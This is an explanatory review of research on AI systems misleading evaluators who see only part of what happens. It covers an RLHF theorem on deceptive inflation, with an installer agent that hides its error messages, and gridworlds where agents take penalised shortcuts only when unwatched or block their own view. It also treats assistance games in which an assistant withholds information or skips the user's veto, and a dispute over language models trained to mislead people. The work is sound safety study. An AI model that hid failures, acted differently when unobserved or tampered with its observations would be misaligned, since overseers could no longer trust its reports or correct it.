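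Much of the theorem follows from Lang and colleagues' choice of definitions. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, half of each definition already holds, and the proof only has to split the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is into its two parts. The theorem assumes that RLHF will learn a worse policy rather than proving it, and gives no estimate of how large or how common the errors are. The earlier result, that standard RLHF maximises J_obs, is more substantial.

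The proof's simplicity makes the theorem general. The splitting argument works for any two policies where one looks better but is worse, however they were selected. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable under the same condition, with J_obs as the proxy. Emmons told AXRP that he expected the same trade-off wherever a process maximises people's beliefs about the outcome, and the proof supports him. He doubted that the theorem would hold with a different reference policy. It doesn't hold for every reference policy, since the learned policy may be truly better than a poor one. But if training makes a model look better and perform worse than it did before, one of the two failures must be present relative to the starting model. The starting model is a more useful reference for a developer than the truly optimal policy, which nobody has.

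The name "overjustification" fits some of these cases badly. In the NumPy example with a trust of 0.9, the agent that skips the installation counts as overjustifying as well as deceptively inflating. The default installation had an underestimation error of 0.25, because the evaluator wasn't quite sure that silence meant success, and an agent that never installs NumPy has none. Its J is also lower, so it meets the definition. But the agent does nothing to justify its behavior to the evaluator, and it removes the error only by no longer doing the good work that the evaluator undervalued.

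### What the argument takes for granted

If the same episode can produce different logs by chance, the splitting argument still works, but standard RLHF is not guaranteed to maximise J_obs. Suppose a logging fault makes the evaluator value one episode at 4 half the time and at 0 otherwise, while another episode always looks worth 0. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the first episode with probability 0.98 or 0.5, depending on the log, which averages 0.74. A preference probability of 0.74 corresponds to a difference in value of about 1.05, although the average observed difference is 2.

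Real people don't follow the choice model, but Lang and colleagues give a small counterexample, with the same structure as the NumPy case, in which no other way of choosing would avoid the problem. One action always leads to a certain observation. The best action usually leads to the same observation but occasionally to a different, visible outcome. If the evaluator favours the shared observation, training picks the action that always produces it, and if the evaluator favours the other outcome, training picks an action that goes straight there, so it never picks the best action. A real evaluator also can't hold probabilities over complete histories of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling beliefs about the few features that affect the reward.

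The most important premise concerns how the evaluator's belief relates to the agent's actual behaviour. An ideal evaluator who knows the policy, as in the cleaning robot example, makes no error on average. If the evaluator knows that the agent always tries CUDA and discards error messages, a silent log always means a hidden failure and gets a rating of −5. With an even chance of success, J_obs is then (11 − 5)/2 = 3, which equals the true value. If the evaluator knows that the agent always stops after installing the drivers, the same silent log correctly gets a rating of 1. With other policies, such an evaluator may still misjudge individual episodes, but the errors cancel out on average.

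To get this benefit, the evaluator must rate the same log differently depending on which policy produced it. In ordinary RLHF, people don't know the policy, and the reward model pools their ratings. Even an evaluator who is well calibrated on the pooled data can teach the agent to hide failures. If half of the silent logs in the training data conceal failures, a suspicion of 0.5 is accurate but below the threshold of 5/6, so the agent learns to hide them. Every silent log then conceals a failure, and a suspicion of 0.5 is no longer accurate.

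Evaluators who notice the change and become more suspicious would push the agent back towards honesty if their new ratings were used in training. But an honest agent that always attempts CUDA never produces a silent log, so evaluators get no evidence that their suspicion is still needed. In the harder NumPy example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always uses the default installation is right to treat silence as success. But training with that belief makes skipping the installation look like a guaranteed 5 points, so the agent stops installing NumPy. On AXRP, Filan raised the general problem that an accurate belief has to match the policy it produces. Emmons said that he and his co-authors had considered choosing the evaluator's belief strategically to get a better policy from training, but had not analysed how training would settle.

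The model also leaves out anything the agent tells the evaluator. The evaluator's observations depend only on the state of the environment, and Lang and colleagues explicitly set aside the case of an AI system that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. An agent that can write its own report has more ways to raise J_obs than one that can only discard error messages, so this omission probably makes the model too optimistic.

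The argument also assumes that the reward model G̃ can be any function of a whole episode, but many reward models, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, add up a score for each step. Such a sum can reproduce G_obs in the CUDA example but not in the NumPy one. With a trust of 0.9, the evaluator rates a silent log 5.5 points above a NumPy error if Python is installed. If the agent has installed nothing, the evaluator rates an empty log only 1 point above the same error. A sum of fixed scores for each state would have to make these two differences equal.

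This may have affected the paper's experiments, which are small simulations of the two examples. Lang and colleagues used the choice formula as the evaluator, so the learning program received exact choice probabilities for pairs of episodes. They fitted one reward to each state and computed the best policy for those rewards. They then varied the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty, with the chance of success fixed at one half. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding to honesty exactly where the formula 5/(5 + r) predicts. The predictions also held in the NumPy example, apart from four settings in which the agent used verbose logging when it should have skipped the installation. Lang and colleagues don't explain these exceptions. A reward model whose fit is a compromise between differences of 5.5 and 1 would undervalue skipping, which would favor verbose logging.

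The simulations confirm that the algebra is right but little else. They involved no language model, real installation or human evaluator, and ten repeated runs gave identical policies. Lang and colleagues answered on the conference's checklist that the paper "does not include experiments". The runs could not test whether a language model trained on real people's ratings would learn to discard its error messages.

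### Whether the agent deceives anyone

Lang and colleagues take their idea of deception from a survey by Park and others, who define it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. In their version, a higher Ē⁺ represents the false beliefs, and a higher J_obs represents the outcome being pursued. The definition doesn't refer to what the agent knows or wants, which Emmons told AXRP was deliberate. Like the robot hand, the installer can start hiding error messages by chance and keep doing it because its ratings improve.

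Some researchers define deception more strictly. Lang and colleagues cite work by Ward and others that makes intention part of the definition. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes research on deceptive reinforcement learning, in which designers make misleading an observer part of the agent's objective. Such an agent may take a route that is poor by its true reward because the route looks ideal for some other goal. The installer has no such objective, but its reward happens to be higher when the evaluator is wrong. Li and colleagues, who restate the theorem, say an agent gains a "deceptive advantage" by exploiting what the evaluator can't see, which suggests more strategy than the theorem requires.

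The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't refer to intent, so it uses the comparison with a reference policy to separate deception from ordinary misunderstanding. An evaluator can overestimate even the best available policy. Suppose two outcomes worth 10 and 8 look the same, as do two others worth 2 and 0. Aiming for the 10 yields 0 half the time, so it averages 5, and the best policy is to take the 8. An evaluator who thinks the 10 and the 8 are equally likely rates that policy at 9, which is 1 point too high. Training has still selected the right policy, and the definition rightly finds no deceptive inflation because there is no better policy to compare it with.

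The incentive can also apply to facts the agent did not cause. In another of the paper's mathematical examples, an episode may begin by chance in a bad state. The best continuation passes through a good state but reveals the bad start, so RLHF selects a shortcut that leaves the start uncertain. Lang and colleagues describe this as hiding bad luck. When the rewards are reversed, the agent gives up some reward to reveal a good start.

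An evaluator's own mistakes can make harmless behaviour count as deceptive. Emmons discusses a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone, who concludes that the robot has cleaned the whole house. He answers that "deceptive" fits best when training selected the behaviour because of the false belief. This restriction is reasonable, but the formal definition omits it and compares two policies regardless of how either came about. The agent that skips NumPy would still count as deceptive under the restriction, because training selects skipping as a result of the evaluator's mistaken trust. Yet it hides nothing, and every line in its log is true. Most people would call that agent lazy and reserve "deceptive" for the one that throws its error messages away.

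## Gridworlds in which the supervisor or the agent misses something

Lang and colleagues worked out the installer's behaviour by calculation. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues trained neural networks on a similar problem, in which a supervisor can identify the outcome of only some episodes. They used a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Gridworlds are much simpler than real tasks, but the experimenter knows the true return and controls what the agent and the supervisor each see.

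### A diamond and a ghost

Each episode starts with the agent, a diamond and a ghost at random positions on a 5 × 5 board. It ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 steps. The true reward is 1 for reaching the diamond and −1 for reaching the ghost. Each step multiplies the reward's value by 0.97, so a nearby diamond is worth more than a distant one.

The program also decides independently whether the diamond's square and the ghost's square are under oversight, each with probability p, called the oversight level. If the agent ends on a square under oversight, the reward function receives the square's type. Otherwise it receives only the fact that the agent reached something. When p is 10 percent, neither square is under oversight in 81 percent of layouts. The agent's input includes the whole board and which squares are under oversight, and therefore what the supervisor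 will miss.

The feedback in this experiment comes from a synthetic supervisor rather than a person, but Lang and Forré count the case among the failures that come from an evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

The simplest baseline, naive training, gives a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and 1 for any other arrival. A supervisor who assumed that every unidentified square was a diamond would give the same rewards. Suppose a ghost without oversight is two steps away and the diamond is five. Going to the ghost earns 0.97², or about 0.94, and going to the diamond earns about 0.86. By choosing the ghost, the agent gains 0.08 in reward but loses 1.80 in true value. The trained agents avoided ghosts under oversight but went to any other ghost that was closer than the diamond, which is deceptive inflation relative to always choosing the diamond.

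A more suspicious supervisor would not help. If the supervisor thinks an unidentified square is a ghost with probability q, reaching any unidentified square earns a reward of 1 − 2q before discounting. The agent goes to the nearer square if q is below one half and avoids both if q is above one half. No value of q makes the reward for reaching an unidentified diamond higher than the reward for reaching an unidentified ghost at the same distance, whereas in the CUDA example enough suspicion gave honesty the higher reward. Cloud and colleagues conclude that no reward function can specify the desired behaviour using the information available.

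A second baseline, data filtering, discards every episode that ends on an unidentified square. This removes the false rewards but leaves an unrepresentative sample. When neither square is under oversight, the only episodes left are those in which the agent reached neither square, so it cannot learn from them where to go. At oversight levels below 40 percent, agents trained this way never learned to take the shortest path to the diamond.

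Cloud and colleagues also trained a comparison agent on only a random share p of the episodes, with a supervisor that identified every final square. This agent eventually learned to go to the diamond almost optimally. The filtered agents therefore failed because of which episodes had labels, not simply because too few did.

### Training two parts of a network separately

Gradient routing controls which part of the network learns from each episode. In ordinary training, the computer works out how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the result, which is called the gradient, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments. In the diamond and ghost experiment it works as follows:

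1. The policy network contains two smaller networks, a diamond expert and a ghost expert, and a gate. The gate takes in the board and produces a number g between 0 and 1. The policy chooses its move from g times the diamond expert's output plus (1 − g) times the ghost expert's output.
2. The agent earns 1 for reaching either square and 0 otherwise, so the reward never depends on the missing information.
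3. If an episode ends on a diamond under oversight, training adjusts the diamond expert, leaves the ghost expert alone and pushes g towards 1. If it ends on a ghost under oversight, training adjusts the ghost expert, leaves the diamond expert alone and pushes g towards 0.
4. If the supervisor cannot identify the final square, training adjusts the whole network in the ordinary way.
5. After training, the researchers fix g at 1 on every board. This cuts out the ghost expert, and the agent heads for diamonds.

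Cloud and colleagues suggest that an effect they call absorption keeps the unidentified episodes from erasing the difference between the two experts. Once the diamond expert is useful for reaching diamonds, the network relies on it in unidentified episodes too, so the other expert is less likely to learn the same skill. Performance was unstable when the researchers removed either the routing or the learned gate.

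The researchers tested the agents on 512 random boards. The steered agent beat the baselines with as little as 1 percent oversight, and with 5 percent it did about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight. The agent with the all-seeing supervisor needed three to four times as many training steps to match the steered agent at 10 percent oversight. That agent eventually achieved a return about 0.2 higher, because the steered agent walks into a ghost on its shortest path to the diamond. Removing the ghost expert removes the tendency to seek ghosts but does not teach the agent to avoid them.

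The method needs correct labels for some good and some bad outcomes, and a designer who knows in advance which behaviours to separate. It also trains the agent to seek ghosts, which is harmless on a board but would be hard to accept if the bad outcome caused real damage during training. After step 5, the diamond expert must also work alone on boards where the gate would have relied on the ghost expert. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that this will not work in general. They add that wanted and unwanted behaviour often draw on the same skills, as with security research and hacking, so removing the unwanted behaviour may damage the wanted behaviour.

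### A supervisor who leaves and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduces a set of test environments built at DeepMind. Each gives the agent rewards from a reward function and has a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. Two of the environments involve missing information, in different ways.

In Absent Supervisor, the agent walks to a goal, and the shortest path crosses a tile with a penalty of 30 points. The reward function applies the penalty only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether this is one of them. The performance function always applies the penalty. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version in which the short path earns 47 points without the penalty and the safe path earns 41. The averages are then:

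| Policy | Reward when watched | Reward when unwatched | Average reward | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the safe path | 41 | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Always take the short path | 17 | 47 | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short path only when unwatched | 41 | 47 | 44 | 29 |

The agent earns most by crossing the tile only when unwatched, which raises its reward by 3 points and lowers its true performance by 12. If it couldn't tell whether the supervisor was there, it would have to choose one path for both cases, and the safe path would earn more. Hidden inspections in just over a fifth of episodes would be enough, because at that rate the expected penalty exceeds the 6 points that the short path saves. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections of this kind.

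Rare oversight leads the agent to ghosts only because the agent can tell where it applies, so hiding the oversight would help in the diamond experiment too. At an oversight level of 10 percent, the average reward under naive training would then be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for a ghost and 1 for a diamond, before discounting. The agent would earn more from the diamond even if it were seven steps further away than the ghost, the largest possible difference on that board.

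In Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by walking onto their squares. At every step, each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out, and the agent earns a reward for each plant that looks watered to it. When the agent steps onto one particular square, a bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. An agent that returned to each plant every ten steps would keep it watered about 87 percent of the time. An agent that stays on the bucket square earns the full reward at every step, although a watered plant left alone for a full episode of 100 steps has only a 5 percent chance of staying wet.

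The two environments differ in whose observation is incomplete. In Absent Supervisor, the agent sees everything and the supervisor misses half of the episodes. In Tomato Watering, the agent blocks its own view with a bucket. This makes the reward wrong, because it is based on that view. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) classes the use of the bucket as tampering, while Leike and colleagues group it with a boat race in which the agent moves back and forth over one arrow. Tampering is the better description, because the reward would be accurate if the agent left its view alone.

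Neither environment involves human feedback, since a program computes both rewards. A person who saw the garden directly would notice the dry plants and could correct the agent, but one watching only through the agent's camera would make the same mistake as the program. Leike and colleagues therefore warn that altered observations may remain a problem for learned rewards, even with sufficient training.

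The researchers trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Both learned to use the bucket and to take the short path when unwatched. The researchers expected this because nothing in the reward favoured the intended behaviour. The results confirm that the incentive exists but show little about how agents would behave if they also had some evidence of what the designers wanted.

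### Learning first where nothing is hidden

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) supplied such evidence in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Their method, MCVL, first trains the agent in a safe version of the environment, where the supervisor is always present or the bucket is missing. The agent learns a reward model and an estimate of future rewards there. It then moves to the full environment, where MCVL checks any experience whose reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction.

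For each check, MCVL makes two copies of the agent and trains each for 5,000 updates, one with the surprising experience and one without it. It then runs both copies and scores them with the agent's current reward model and estimate of future rewards. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, MCVL discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In Absent Supervisor, for example, the agent has learned to expect a penalty for crossing the tile. The first time it crosses without the supervisor present, it receives no penalty. A copy of the agent trained on this experience crosses the tile more often, but scores lower because the current reward model still predicts the penalty. MCVL therefore prevents the agent from learning that it can cross without a penalty when the supervisor is absent.

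Across 10 runs in each environment, MCVL reached about the same true performance as an agent trained directly on the true reward. The same learning algorithm without MCVL exploited the flawed reward in both environments. Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the reward model after the safe training and dropping the checks. In Absent Supervisor, 9 of 10 runs then ended with lower true performance than the worst run trained on the true reward, because without the checks the agent exploited errors in the frozen reward model.

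The researchers also examined an older approach, which penalises an agent for departing from a safe policy. They used four versions of a calculation to check whether any penalty strength would rank the desired policy above both the safe starting policy and the hacking one. For Tomato Watering, a suitable strength existed for none of the runs in three versions and for 30 percent of them in the fourth. For Absent Supervisor, one existed for every run in two versions and for 40 and 50 percent of runs in the others. This approach may therefore be enough in some settings of Absent Supervisor, although a strength that works for one run might not work for another.

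Both of MCVL's successes rely on information that the full environments don't provide. In Absent Supervisor, the agent starts with training in which the supervisor sees everything. In Tomato Watering, MCVL works only if the simulation it uses to score the copies tracks the true state of the plants regardless of the bucket. A designer who had that information during ordinary training could use it to correct the reward directly. The method is more useful when such information is available only at first, for example when engineers can watch a system closely before release but not afterwards.

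MCVL also rejected harmful experiences less consistently when the environment showed ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change that should not have mattered. It would not help with the boat in CoastRunners, because a reward model that had already learned to reward hitting the targets would also give circling a high reward.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimate of each copy's true return is wrong by at most ε, accepting an experience can lower the true return of the resulting copy by at most 2ε. The worst case occurs when MCVL scores one copy ε too high and the other ε too low. In the table above, crossing the tile when unwatched loses 12 points, so MCVL is certain to reject it only if ε is below 6. The proof covers one decision at a time, so it does not rule out small losses that add up.

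### When the agent is missing information

The tomato agent chose to block its view, but an agent may also lack information without having caused the gap. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies how this affects a reward model trained on human comparisons. One of its examples is a chat assistant, which sees the user's messages but not the user's goals or beliefs.

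The correct reward for the same observation can differ depending on what happened before. Suppose the cleaning robot's camera shows a closed kitchen door. If the robot cleaned the kitchen a few minutes ago, the kitchen is 90 percent likely to be clean. If the family has cooked since, that probability is 20 percent. If returning to the charger is worth 1 when the kitchen is clean and −1 when it is dirty, the expected reward is 0.8 in the first case and −0.6 in the second.

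A reward model without memory receives only the image of the door, so it must give both cases the same number. If the cases are equally common, the best number on average is 0.1, which is wrong by 0.7 each time. Neither more comparisons nor a more careful evaluator would fix this. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters can represent the truth.

Zolnouri and Cayci replace the latest observation with the agent's belief, which is the probability it assigns to each hidden state given everything it has observed. To update this belief, the agent first predicts how the hidden state may have changed, then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. Suppose the robot assigns a 90 percent probability to the kitchen being clean, and a clean kitchen has a 10 percent chance of becoming dirty each hour. After an hour, that probability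 falls to 81 percent. If the robot then hears a noise that is four times as likely from a dirty kitchen, the probability falls to about 52 percent.

These updates require a model of how the environment changes and what the agent observes in each state. In practice the agent learns this model from data, so it contains errors, and each update can add to the error in the belief. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that, under certain conditions, the expected error after t steps is at most

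c · (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), where α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) must be less than 1.

Here c grows with the errors in the learned model. The number κ_P measures how much the possible next states from different states overlap, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. Both range from 0 to 1. If α is 0.5, the belief error is at most 2c, however long the episode lasts.

Zolnouri and Cayci then bound the error in the learned reward by a sum of three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people supply more. The second comes from errors in the agent's beliefs and remains until the model of the environment improves. The third is a bias from regularisation, a standard adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons leave some features of the reward poorly determined. The bound applies only to the reward model, and they leave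 a guarantee for the policy trained on it to future work.

The condition on α is hard to meet. It holds most easily when the environment's past states soon stop affecting its current one, but memory is most valuable when hidden facts persist. In the kitchen example, a dirty kitchen stays dirty until somebody cleans it, so κ_P is only about 0.1. If a noise is 80 percent likely when the kitchen is dirty and 20 percent likely when it is clean, κ_Φ is 0.4 and α is about 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the robot's beliefs might still be accurate enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

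## An assistant that shares the user's goals and still withholds information

The installer hid its error messages because RLHF rewarded it for the evaluator's approval. An obvious remedy is a system that pursues what the person wants, whether or not this earns approval. An assistance game models such a system mathematically. A person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows which outcomes earn it. The assistant has to learn this from what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games "remove incentives for deception", because the assistant's reward depends on the true goal and not on human feedback.

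Researchers trained an assistant for a building game in Minecraft where only the player knows which house to build. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 27 percent of the house and cut the player's own building actions from 200 to 158. It also reduced the work for real players. But both the player and the assistant could see every block, so the assistant had no opportunity to hide anything.

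In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) model a user and an assistant who may each see only part of the environment. They ask whether an assistant with exactly the user's goals would ever have a reason to reduce what the user sees.

In the simplest example, an assistant that shares the user's goals does not withhold information. The assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its failures. An agent that maximised the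 true return in the earlier installer example would also be honest.

### Telling the user something by hiding something

An action counts as observation interference if another action would have the same effect on the environment and the immediate reward but give the user a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the environment. For example, a full log is more informative than a copy without the error messages, because someone could make the copy from the full log but not the other way around. Because the two actions must have the same effects, the definition excludes cases where the assistant leaves the user uninformed only because informing them would get in the way of the task.

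Suppose a user asks for a list of ten CUDA versions so they can install one. The list shows which versions are available, but only the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Installing a version that is both available and compatible earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.

If four versions are available and one of them is compatible, a user who picks from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the user always succeeds. Removing any version counts as interference, yet Emmons and colleagues show that every optimal pair of policies for user and assistant involves interference. The user doesn't need to know about it, because treating the shortened list as if it were complete leads to the right choice.

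The assistant interferes here because it knows something the user doesn't and has no other way to tell the user. If the user observes everything the assistant observes, some optimal pair of policies avoids interference. The same holds if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages, since it could then name the compatible versions and leave the list unchanged. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

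### Why more information still can't hurt

According to a classic result in decision theory, free information never makes a lone decision-maker worse off, because they can always ignore it. This is consistent with the user doing better with the shorter CUDA list, because that list contains information that the full list lacks. A user who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can infer that every remaining version is compatible. They lose some facts about availability but gain the facts about compatibility that they need. If the assistant removed versions at random, the user would lose facts about availability without learning anything about compatibility.

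Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, taking into account what the user can infer from how the assistant chooses its actions. They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this sense. In the main step, they take an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy interferes and replace that policy with a more informative one that has the same effects. The user could convert the more informative signal into the original one and act as before, which would produce the same outcome, so the new pair is also optimal.

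This step doesn't work for the CUDA list. A user who received the full list could not reconstruct the shortened one, because that would require knowing which versions are incompatible.

The result also depends on the shared goal. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe two rivals who each search one of two places for a treasure, and who get half each if both or neither find it. An adviser who tells only one of them where it is raises that player's average share from 1/2 to 3/4, while telling both leaves each at 1/2. In another game, revealing part of the truth to both players helps one of them, but revealing all of it doesn't.

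Even when the goals are the same, a higher payoff can come with less control for the user. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files and can run it, ask the user first or drop it. The user knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

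| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer has the old system | 3 | −5 |
| Computer has the new system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average payoff is 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the user's veto half the time. Garber and colleagues find that more information or communication never lowers the shared payoff, but that adding a limited communication channel can make the assistant ask less often.

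### Learning what the user prefers

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the user. Emmons and colleagues describe a user who picks one of two machines for a computing job, and an assistant that will later pick a machine for another job on the user's behalf. Some machines are built for work on graphics processors (GPUs) and others for work on ordinary processors (CPUs) from Intel or AMD. The user cares a lot about the type of machine and a little about the processor's brand, but the assistant knows neither preference.

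If both available machines are CPU machines, the user's choice shows only which brand they prefer. The assistant can alter the display so that one looks like a GPU machine, and the choice then shows which type they prefer instead. A good choice is worth 1 for the first job and 10 for the later one. If the assistant would otherwise have to guess the type, a truthful display gives an average of 1 + 5 = 6. The false display gives an average of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, because the user can no longer tell the brands apart but the assistant gets the later job right.

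This interferes at the level of the whole policy as well as the single action. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because another optimal pair avoids it. The user could choose the first machine to signal a preference for GPUs and the second to signal a preference for CPUs, regardless of brand. But a user who picks the machine they like best would never signal this way, and with such a user the assistant does better to interfere.

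Messages from the assistant to the user don't remove this incentive, because the user has the missing information. Emmons and colleagues prove that unlimited communication in both directions removes it. One question is enough to learn a lasting preference, although they justify the example by pointing out that asking the user before each of many decisions would be a nuisance. With these payoffs, asking yields 11 points minus whatever the user loses by answering, so the false display is better only if that loss is more than half a point.

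### Making a decision easier

The assistant may have a reason to withhold information even when neither it nor the user has private information. Suppose a user has to choose between two options for a command. The worse option is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which option is better.

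The user is Boltzmann-rational, so they err more often when the options are closer in value. With β = 1, a user who has read the manual chooses correctly 73 percent of the time when the better option is worth 1 and 99.9 percent of the time when it is worth 7, for an average value of about 3.86. A user who has read the summary expects the better option to be worth 4 and chooses it 98 percent of the time, for an average value of about 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by showing the summary.

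Emmons and colleagues explain that the manual is more complicated and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't depend on the length of the text and uses the same β for both documents. In their formula, people are careless when the stakes are low, and the summary helps only because it hides how low the stakes sometimes are. Whether real users of manuals behave this way is an empirical question.

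The formula also implies that the manual is better for less reliable users, those with β below about 0.77. At β = 0.1, the manual averages 2.60, compared with 2.39 for the summary. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a single decision, extra information never hurts a user whose β is low enough. It hurts a sufficiently reliable but imperfect user if it shows only how much better the best option is.

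Communication would not remove the assistant's incentive to withhold information, because the user's problem is not a lack of information. The incentive disappears if the user always picks the option with the higher expected value.

### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which interference has a downside. A user chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. Only the user can see the first number. The assistant sees the second number for some of the products and can hide products from the user. Its best strategy is to hide those whose second number it expects to be lowest. The user chooses among the rest by the first number alone, without drawing any conclusion from which products are missing.

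For a user who always picks the visible product with the highest first number, the set-up gives these averages:

| Products hidden | First number of the chosen product | Second number, if the assistant sees all five | Total value | Total value if the assistant sees none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
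| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

If the assistant sees all five second numbers, hiding two or three products is best. Hiding four is no better than hiding none, because the user has only one product left and cannot use what they know to choose. If the assistant sees none of the second numbers, hiding products only does harm. If the user and assistant could pool their information, they would average about 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little over half of the gain that pooling would bring.

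The simulations, with 30,000 trials per setting, show the same trade-off. The assistant did best by hiding more products when it could see more of the second numbers. When the user chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, even though it saw only two of the second numbers, because it was then effectively making the choice itself. Emmons and colleagues leave open whether these patterns hold in other games.

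### What the user has to know

The same shortened list can inform one user and mislead another, depending on what they know about the assistant. Emmons and colleagues prove that, like the evaluator who knows the installer's policy, a user who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can form calibrated beliefs even if the assistant interferes. Events that a calibrated user considers 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Interference only makes such a user less certain, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". If the assistant's policy changes between rounds, the user also has to know how it changes. A user who doesn't know the policy can still form calibrated beliefs if they have calibrated probabilities for the policies the assistant might have.

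Few users of a real product know any of this. A user who doesn't know that the assistant filters the CUDA list will install the right version but may wrongly conclude that the other versions are unavailable. That mistake could affect a later decision, such as whether to replace the software that is incompatible with them.

The assistant faces the same problem in reverse. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an assistant should infer from a person's action depends on the person's whole policy. If the assistant in the computing example wrongly assumes that the user signals a preference for GPUs by choosing the first machine, it learns the wrong preference. An assistance game therefore still requires an accurate model of people, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge. Even with such a model, computing an optimal pair of policies is intractable in general. *Provably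 Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods for a narrower case, in which only the person has private information.

All these results show that withholding information is not in itself evidence of a corrupted reward. They concern ideal assistants, so they don't show that any existing system hides things for its users' benefit. The installer that discards error messages and the assistant that filters the CUDA list both give the user less information than they could, but only the filtering raises the true average, while discarding errors lowers it. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from user ratings, because both kinds of hiding can improve them. The developer would have to run the same tasks with and without the hiding and compare the true results.

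## Evaluators short of time, and a disputed experiment

On tasks with known answers, researchers can compare people's ratings with the true results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and reported that RLHF made language models better at convincing people but hardly more accurate. After examining the training code, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs may explain much of the result. The alleged bugs mostly concern what the reward model and the policy could read, so the dispute is also about partial observation.

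Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. Other researchers had already made models misleading on purpose, for instance by telling them to deceive people or training them on malicious behaviour. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models also become misleading under "standard, innocuous practices". Their critics mainly dispute that the training was standard.

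### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used reading comprehension questions from QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined which option was correct. The model had to pick one of the two and write an argument for it.

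The programming task used APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic problems. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

Both starting models had 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 first learned to imitate example answers and arguments, and DeepSeek-Coder learned to imitate reference solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trained them on one of three rewards:

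- **Task-specific reward model, for question answering.** It learned to predict people's verdicts on answers and their arguments. Those people had instructions to do their best and no time limit.
- **General reward model, for question answering.** It learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users write a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one.
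- **Two simple tests, for programming.** There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program gave a reward of 1 if the answer passed the problem's two easiest unit tests.

The programming reward is modeled on what evaluators did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

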